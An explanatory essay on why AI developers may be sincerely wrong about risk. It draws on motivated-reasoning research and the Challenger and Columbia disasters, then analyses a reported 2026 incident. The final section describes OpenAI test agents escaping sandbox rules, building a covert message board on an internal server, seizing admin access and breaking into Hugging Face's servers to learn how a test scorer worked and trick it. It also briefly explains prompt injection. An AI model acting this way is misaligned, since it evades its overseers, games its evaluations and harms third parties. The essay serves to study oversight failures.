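# Oversight of AI developers when nobody is knowingly cutting corners

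## What does it mean for a developer to be sincerely wrong about risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Governments, customers and the public must then decide how far to rely on that judgement. A company may lie about the risk, but its staff may also honestly believe something false, which calls for a different kind of check.

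Suppose two companies each publish the false statement "this model is safe to release". At the lying company, the people who approved the statement have seen test results that contradict it and have hidden them. At the sincere company, the people who approved it believe it and use the model themselves. Everyone else faces the same danger in either case. An investigator who searched the lying company's files would find the hidden results, or a worried employee might hand them over. But the sincere company has hidden nothing, and its employees would truthfully tell an investigator that they know of no problem.

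A developer's sincere belief about risk can be false for several reasons. One is ignorance, where the model fails in a way that no existing test would have revealed and the evidence at the time favoured release. Another is negligence, where the company skipped a test that any competent developer would have run. A third is sincere overconfidence, where the staff examined the evidence but believed that a risk was lower, or better understood, than the evidence warranted, much as NASA's managers did before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Deception differs from all three because the company says things it does not believe.

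Sincere error and negligence can overlap in practice. A team that wants to release a model may stop testing once the results look good and sincerely think it has done enough, which is part negligence and part overconfidence. It can also be unclear whether a company is sincere, because people within it know different things. An engineer may know of a bad result that the executive who signs the company's statement about risk has never seen.

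### The parts of a release decision

A frontier developer is a company whose models are at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Frameworks typically name capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might need tighter security before anyone outside the company can use it. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an audit, an independent party examines whether the developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. A red team is a group that looks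 for ways a system, plan or argument could fail.

A developer that calls a model safe to release is judging that the tests measured the right abilities, that the model stayed below the threshold, and that the safeguards will hold. It can be honestly mistaken about any of these.

### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), is the standard account of how capable people misread evidence in front of them. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. The kind of motivated reasoning that concerns overseers comes from directional goals. People weigh evidence so that it favours the conclusion they want, without realising it.

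Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search their memories for facts and rules that would support that conclusion and come back with a lopsided sample. They do not notice that a different wish would have brought different material to mind, so they feel they are being objective.

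Several of the experiments that Kunda reviews put people in a position similar to that of a company reading its own test results. In one, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious, so prior beliefs about caffeine probably don't explain it. In another, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that used different methods and reached opposite conclusions about deterrence. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disliked, citing problems such as small samples and missing controls, and came away more extreme than before. A further caffeine experiment found that careful reading did not remove the bias. People with a reason to disbelieve a study could still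 tell its strong points from its weak ones, but they rated its methods as less sound than other readers did.

Kunda acknowledges that the evidence for the memory-search mechanism is mostly indirect, and that prior beliefs could explain the results of some individual studies. The evidence that wishes affect conclusions at all is stronger. Expertise does not prevent this. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan points to research in which expert scientists skewed their deliberate evaluations of evidence towards the results they hoped to see.

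For example, a developer might run three tests of whether a model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Two results are reassuring and one is alarming. The team examines the alarming test, finds that its set-up was unrealistic, and disregards the result. Nobody examines the reassuring tests as carefully, though they share the flaw. Every criticism the team makes is correct, and a reader of its safety case would find reasoned arguments throughout.

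Kunda's limit also implies that people can be biased only as far as they can find plausible arguments. In a field with settled standards of proof, they soon run into a rule that blocks the conclusion they want. Testing for dangerous abilities in AI has fewer such standards, so a motivated team has a good deal of room to reach the conclusion it prefers. Asking the team to be fair probably would not help much. In a follow-up to the death-penalty experiment, telling people to be objective and unbiased had no effect, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

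### Delusion and deception

Kunda studied individuals, mostly with little at stake. Large construction projects offer a similar case involving organisations and large sums of money. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) examines why planners so regularly underestimate the cost of railways and tunnels. It groups the causes into honest mistakes, deliberate manipulation and bad luck. Managers usually blame bad luck. The article sets out a model for each of the other two causes.

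The delusion model is psychological. Planners focus on the plan and obstacles of the project in front of them and construct a story in which it succeeds, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Students who gave "realistic" predictions for finishing a thesis took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. Planners also stick too closely to the first number they see. In one experiment, researchers gave experienced estate agents the same information about a house but varied its listing price by up to 11 percent either way. The listing price affected their valuations, but the agents insisted it had not, even after hearing the results. They were sincerely wrong without any obvious wish to believe what they did, so overconfidence does not always need a motive.

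The deception model comes from economics. In this model, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. For example, a city competing for national funds knows more about its proposed tramway than the ministry does and has a reason to understate the cost. Short time horizons and unclear responsibility increase the temptation to do so.

Deception and delusion require different remedies. For deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend making the proposer pay part of any overrun, requiring private financiers to risk their own capital, opening forecasts to independent review and, for the most egregious cases, criminal penalties. These measures change what people are willing to say, given what they believe. Planners who believe their own forecast don't expect to be penalized, so the threat of a penalty influences them much less. Correcting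 delusion requires changing the belief, and the article's main recommendation is to base forecasts on how similar past projects turned out.

The split is not perfectly clean, because some of Kunda's evidence suggests that accountability can also improve honest thinking. People who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A review that begins after a company has made up its mind may therefore do little to improve the company's thinking.

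Which model fits best depends on whether forecasters get quick, clear feedback and whether their incentives match those of the people who rely on them. Weather forecasters have both and do well. Small entrepreneurs who own most of their company have no one to deceive but little chance to learn. A third of them consider success certain, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. Makers of computer games get plenty of feedback, yet they keep announcing release dates they miss because the announcements discourage people from buying a rival's game. The largest errors come where both feedback and incentives are poor, as in rail. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

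A frontier developer looks more like a railway promoter than a weather forecaster, because it gets little feedback on its risk estimates and profits from releasing models. Catastrophes are rare, each model differs from the last, and a developer whose release does no visible harm learns little about how close that release came to causing it. An overseer should probably expect both delusion and deception, in proportions that are hard to know from outside.

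### Telling the cases apart

Honest random errors should be too optimistic about as often as they are too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, tested this on 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. If overruns were a coin toss, about 129 projects would have gone over budget, with a standard deviation of eight. About 222 did, or 86 percent, which is too many to be chance, and the average project cost 28 percent more than its estimate.

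An outsider could run the same test on an AI developer that recorded its predictions, though the sample would be small. Suppose the developer made eight forecasts of how dangerous its coming models would be. If its errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, the chance that all eight forecasts were too reassuring would be 1 in 256. The chance that at least six were would be about 1 in 7, so that result would prove very little. The errors may well not be independent, because a single faulty test used on every model could push every forecast in the same direction, even if nobody was hiding anything or engaging in wishful thinking. Outsiders also mostly see the models that a company releases. If the developer wrongly judged a model dangerous and shelved it, they might never hear of the mistake, so the errors they could see would tend to be optimistic even if the developer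 was unbiased.

Even a clean result would leave the harder question open. One-sided errors are unlikely to be random, but motivated error and deception both produce them, so they are neither evidence of sincerity nor proof of lying. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl recognized this and argued that lying was the best explanation because estimates had not improved in 70 years, and a whole profession was unlikely to fool itself for that long. They conceded that they had no final proof. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who had attributed the same overruns to optimism, replied that experts often fail to learn from their own or other people's mistakes. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts that he and Kahneman later agreed that the answer was "both", with deliberate distortion playing a larger part as the stakes and political pressure rise.

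Kunda's work suggests that a strong incentive can shape what people believe without their noticing. Showing that an AI developer stood to gain from a low estimate of risk therefore does not show that it lied. The 2002 article leaves out this possibility because it treats optimism that follows incentives as deception by definition. Flyvbjerg himself cites experiments in which a sense of power made people more optimistic about risks, which would apply to the executives who approve releases.

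Evidence of what people believed at the time separates a lie from a sincere mistake. Joe Cahill, the premier who started the Sydney Opera House on an artificially low budget, told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop it, which reveals an intention. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in its 1987 prospectus that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The prospectus alone cannot show whether the directors believed the figure. For an AI developer, the useful comparison is between private and public risk estimates. A sincerely overconfident company plans around the same numbers it publishes, while a lying one keeps a different set in private. If the private and public numbers match, an investigator can still check whether staff held welcome and unwelcome test results to the same standard.

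### Who oversees developers today

In the United States, much of the formal oversight comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

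*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If a developer's assessment is overconfident, an honest summary of it will be overconfident too.

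SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The good-faith requirement denies the exemption to liars, and the reasonableness requirement should deny it to negligent companies while protecting merely ignorant ones. Sincere overconfidence is harder to judge. A sincerely overconfident developer meets the good-faith requirement, so the exemption depends on whether its belief was reasonable, and people engaged in motivated reasoning have already found ways to make their beliefs look reasonable.

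The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI systems. Its independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) described a recent request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version (2026) adds that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

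Private assessors fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues found that most work from public information and public products, and that when a developer grants deeper access, it can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The model could still be dangerous, because a sincere company can be mistaken about its risks.

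## How do competent organisations come to accept danger?

NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is one of the best-documented cases of skilled people accepting a danger that their own records described. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under contract, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the trouble with the joint back to 1977.

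### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty kept hot gas away from both. The designers expected the pressure of ignition to close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to it.

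Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings in flight, but it did. It damaged rings in the joint at the nozzle and in the "field joints" between segments. A field joint later failed on Challenger.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep on a primary ring | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Acceptable, because analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
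| January 1985, at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable", in Thiokol's words |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; erosion on its backup | A formal constraint on launching, which Marshall's booster manager waived for each later flight |
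| October 1985, at 75°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |

The original standard allowed no erosion, but by 1984 it allowed up to 0.090 inches, with a laboratory margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. The engineers concluded that this particular ring had never been able to seal, and that the putty had hidden the fault because the leak test pressure was too low. They expected testing at higher pressure to catch such rings in future. At the hearings Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the field joints.

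The remedy also did harm, because air from the leak test blew holes in the putty that focused hot gas on the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in two stages, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent. Both organisations knew that the test could contribute to erosion, but they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

Meanwhile, a warning about the backup ring had little effect. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one with no dependable backup, and NASA then waived its own requirement for one. Managers kept believing that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and a top-level review in February 1985 still cited "redundancy" as a reason to fly. Participants in that review received a one-page version of an 18-page analysis. It left out temperature altogether, including the full version's point that cold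 made leaks more likely.

Some of Thiokol's engineers were by now alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a specialist on the seals, warned his vice-president of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" But in December, while its team was still looking for a solution, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it".

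### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's laboratory tests had shown that the rings recovered more slowly when cold. When the metal surfaces moved apart as they would at ignition, a ring at 75°F lost contact with them for 2.4 seconds, while a ring at 50°F had still not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes.

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call on the evening of 27 January. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, challenged the reasoning. He later told the Commission that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would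 not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring at 75°F. Someone else asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not.

Thiokol's team left the call for a planned five minutes and stayed away for thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

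Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he only noticed the reversal days later. The engineers could not have met that standard, because cold made a leak more likely but not certain. Even on Challenger, five of the six field joints held.

They could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The people on the call looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern, but the people on the call did not compare them with the temperatures of flights without damage. When the Commission later made that comparison for the field joints, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven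 flights with damage would include the four coldest would be under half a percent. All four came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, but that does not explain the pattern, because among the fifteen flights with the higher pressure in the field joints, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones.

The officials with final authority over the launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Mulloy considered the question settled at his level. The launch director told the Commission that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

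### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), by the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman, reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed far more often than that, 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the failure rate of a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

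NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with management. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of the shuttle's main engines failing at 1 in 300, while NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, who were judging their own company's engines, estimated 1 in 10,000.

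Before Challenger, managers could point to 24 flights without a disaster. That was weak evidence for their estimate of the risk, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight, 24 flights would all be safe 79 percent of the time. The damage to the O-rings was better evidence. Managers noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. He also found that the formula NASA used to predict erosion fitted its own data badly, with some measurements twice as high as predicted.

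Feynman wrote that the managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for people inside NASA or outside it. He did not settle whether they believed their own figure.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because she thought it was a case of misconduct. She expected to find managers who had calculated the odds and broken safety rules to keep to a schedule, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but she changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) argues that the launch was a mistake and that the supposed violations followed NASA's own procedures. For example, a waiver sounded reckless to the Commission but was a formal step in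 NASA's process.

She calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard because nothing bad followed. Engineers and managers encountered the damage one case at a time. Because the shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, they expected some wear on every flight. Many flights came back with no damage to the boosters, and when damage appeared, the engineers found a local cause, made a repair and ran tests. Each decision to continue seemed reasonable and helped justify the next.

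Vaughan also explains why nobody else stepped in. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on summaries from the team whose judgement they were supposed to check. She calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure can conceal a problem without anyone hiding it. Information was also lost on the conference call. After Thiokol's private discussion, people at the other sites did not know that its engineers still objected, nor did the engineers know that people elsewhere had expected a cancellation. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected further damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe.

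If Vaughan is right, the threat of punishment would have done little, just as it does little to deter planners who believe their own forecasts. She would still hold the decision-makers responsible, but she puts more weight on changing the goals and structures that shaped their choices. She suggests frequent visits by regulators, who may notice what insiders take for granted.

The Commission's findings are harder on the managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. It also reported that the July 1985 launch constraint never reached the next level of management, although NASA required Marshall to pass such constraints up. That looks like a broken rule, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that no rules were violated. The sociologist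 Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscures the power that managers held over engineers.

Vaughan's account is most convincing on the years before the Challenger launch. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest to stop the launch, testified that he had been comfortable with flying in conditions like those of earlier flights. The account is less convincing on the last night, when executives with a valuable contract overruled their own engineers. The executives may still have been sincere, because wanting to please a customer can lead to motivated reasoning. But following the rules doesn't show that people believed what they said, and Vaughan sometimes moves quickly from one to the other.

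Reporting the damage to NASA headquarters did not stop the flights either. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that listed the earlier damage to the joints and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office at headquarters. Seventeen years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

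The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable images. Because shuttles had always returned safely after foam strikes, managers came to see the strikes as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area of the tank struck a booster. Managers set the deadline for the analysis after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. They were also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

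While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch in 1986.

The Board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. The Board did not expect renewed vigilance to last. Graham Warwick reported in Flight International that the Board had "no confidence" that such vigilance would keep the shuttle safe beyond a few years, and that it recommended an independent engineering authority.

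Vaughan took part in the Board's investigation of Columbia, so the accident is not a fully independent test of her theory. But the design requirement, the foam strikes and the refused requests for images are on record and do not depend on her interpretation.

### How the process works

The two accidents developed in roughly the same way:

1. A system behaves in a way its designers did not intend, and nothing terrible happens.
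2. Engineers study the fault and find a reason to tolerate it. The tolerated level becomes the new standard, so people compare the next fault with the last one and not with the original design.
3. The finding travels upward in shorter and shorter summaries, which keep the conclusion and drop the doubts.
4. A schedule makes stopping expensive, while carrying on requires no special decision.
5. Anyone who wants to stop must show that this time is different. They often lack the data to do so, because the organisation thought the question was settled and had little reason to collect more.

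Nobody has to lie at any point. The second step is probably the easiest for an outsider to detect, as long as the original standard is in writing and the outsider compares current practice with it.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies have already begun this process. In an attack called "prompt injection", someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI model may mistake for its user's. In an essay that Willison (2025) discusses, Rehberger argues that companies let models act on untrusted material and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". They take the absence of a successful attack as evidence of security, much as NASA took safe landings as evidence that the O-rings were safe.

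### Groupthink

Before Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger accident, the usual explanation was groupthink, according to Astronomy magazine. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1972 to explain failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He proposed that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He thought this was more likely when the group was under stress, cut off from outside opinion, and led by someone who stated a preference early.

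Experiments have supported parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to discuss and trained some leaders to promote their own solution and others to invite ideas. Teams with promotional leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other well made no difference, although cohesion was central to Janis's theory. In 1992 Marlene Turner and colleagues found that cohesion led to worse decisions when the group also felt its image was under threat. Most such experiments use students in short sessions, so they are a limited guide to teams that have worked together for years.

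Groupthink also only partly fits the Challenger call. The participants worked for different organisations in three places, and they argued for hours. The silence when a manager asked for objections does fit, as does the effect of senior people making their views plain. But the theory explains less about the previous nine years, when engineers disagreed openly and the standard for acceptable erosion still loosened. A better-run meeting on 27 January might have helped Boisjoly be heard, but it would still have begun from the assumption that some erosion was normal.

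### What accident reports leave out

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, and they already know which warning turned out to matter. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know rated it. Those who knew the outcome were largely unaware that it had influenced them. Boisjoly's memo now looks decisive for the same reason, but in 1985 it was one of many documents about one of many components. Vaughan acknowledges the advantage of hindsight when she describes what the engineers could have done differently.

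It is also hard to tell how often the same habits lead to disaster, because few people investigate organisations that relaxed their standards and had no accident. Shuttles returned safely from all 87 flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, even though foam came off during many of them.

Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight and never caused the loss of a shuttle. He found that NASA had not treated their faults more strictly. The original rule certified an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which it had already found a crack. It then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

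NASA may have been either lucky or right about the blades. Engineers often learn that a fault is harmless, and they are then right to relax the standard. Feynman accepted that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, but he objected that NASA did not know whether they would always grow slowly enough for a blade to survive the flight.

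## Why did OpenAI carry on after warnings before the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but more than six weeks before the break-in, staff had seen agents breaking the rules of their test environment. OpenAI let the agents keep working after that, and after a security alert in June. In July, it restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise of an internal server.

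The main source for these decisions is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. It reconstructs many of the agents' actions to the minute but describes the staff's decisions in only a few sentences.

### From the first sighting to the restart

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or to contact one another. They could get software packages from an internal server that ran a product called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the notes, added their own, and came to use the server as a message board.

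Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told, if anyone. The work continued. Even an outsider who didn't understand AI could have asked who had decided that it was acceptable for agents to break the rule against internet access. The outsider could also have asked how many other agents were using the board, since agents had been leaving messages there for two weeks.

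On 26 June agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator powers over the server. ExploitGym measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

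The most useful question for an outsider to ask at that point was probably what the staff would have to see before they stopped it. The outsider might also have asked what else the agents had changed. The agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before, but OpenAI's description of events suggests that responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it stopped working. The next day responders found the unauthorised account, unauthorised software and altered settings, which amounted to an administrator-level compromise. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. Cybersecurity tests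 resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. In an X post that WIRED quoted in August, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

The leaders knew about the compromise, so an outsider could still have asked whether the repair addressed the agents' behaviour or only the route they had used this time. The model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change what the model had learned. Three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server were another small clue. They were consistent with the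 repair having worked, but they also meant that something was still trying to get out. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time.

### The break-in and its discovery

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that put the number of agents involved at about 700. The agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

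Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours, 54 days after the first sighting. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and realised that they and Hugging Face were probably investigating the same incident. The alert had come from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's monitoring never detected the Hugging Face break-in itself.

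### Were staff overconfident?

Sincere overconfidence fits the advice of 27 June fairly well. The on-call staff had traced the alert to its source and knew about the message board, so they had the central fact. They may have thought the activity was harmless because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and scanning a network during such a test can look like part of the task. Tracing the alert to one of the company's own tests may also have reassured them by seeming to rule out an intruder. They would then have been right that nobody had broken in, but would not have asked whether the agents were still contained.

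Some of OpenAI's other choices also suggest that it did not seriously expect its agents to escape. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, the company had tested and validated the sandbox. It also had automated monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It probably would have used them here too if it had seriously expected an escape. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

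The evidence for normalization of deviance is weaker at OpenAI than it was at NASA, where the same teams dealt with the O-rings for years. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff in June knew about the sighting in May. Two separate groups may each have tolerated a breach once, without either becoming used to it.

The burden of proof does resemble NASA's. The on-call staff treated carrying on as the default when they advised that stopping the run "was not required". OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The alert of 27 June was not a false positive, because the staff had confirmed that the activity was real. Under the new rule, they should have paused the run if the alert had counted as severe enough.

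### Did the warnings reach the right people?

There is better evidence that information was not passed on. Responders linked the ExploitGym run to a message board on 27 June, but eight days later the incident response leaders still did not know the board existed. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since nothing published suggests that staff covered up the board.

As a remedy, OpenAI is writing clearer rules on which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The team that saw the message board in May may therefore have had no clear instruction to report it. OpenAI also says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so agents leaving each other notes might have seemed to be neither.

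But missing information cannot explain why the people who had the information let the work go on. The team in May had seen agents on the internet, and the on-call staff in June knew about the message board. Even the leaders who did not know about the board had evidence that an internal server was compromised at administrator level, which was alarming in itself. OpenAI's statement about these leaders also combines a failure of reporting with a failure of judgement. Someone could have told them about the board, but they might still not have seen its significance.

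This explanation also comes from OpenAI, whose leaders would otherwise take more of the blame. WIRED asked why the staff who knew had not told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson gave no reason and repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

### Were staff too busy?

Workload is the explanation with the least published evidence. OpenAI has not said how many alerts its on-call staff were handling, how many people were on duty, or how long they spent on the 27 June alert. The dates weakly suggest thin staffing, since 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the server failed on Independence Day, when many companies have fewer people at work. But responders began stopping the tests on Sunday 19 July, so a weekend shift could evidently stop a run when the danger looked serious enough. By then, though, the agents were taking over part of OpenAI's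 cloud systems and the danger was much plainer.

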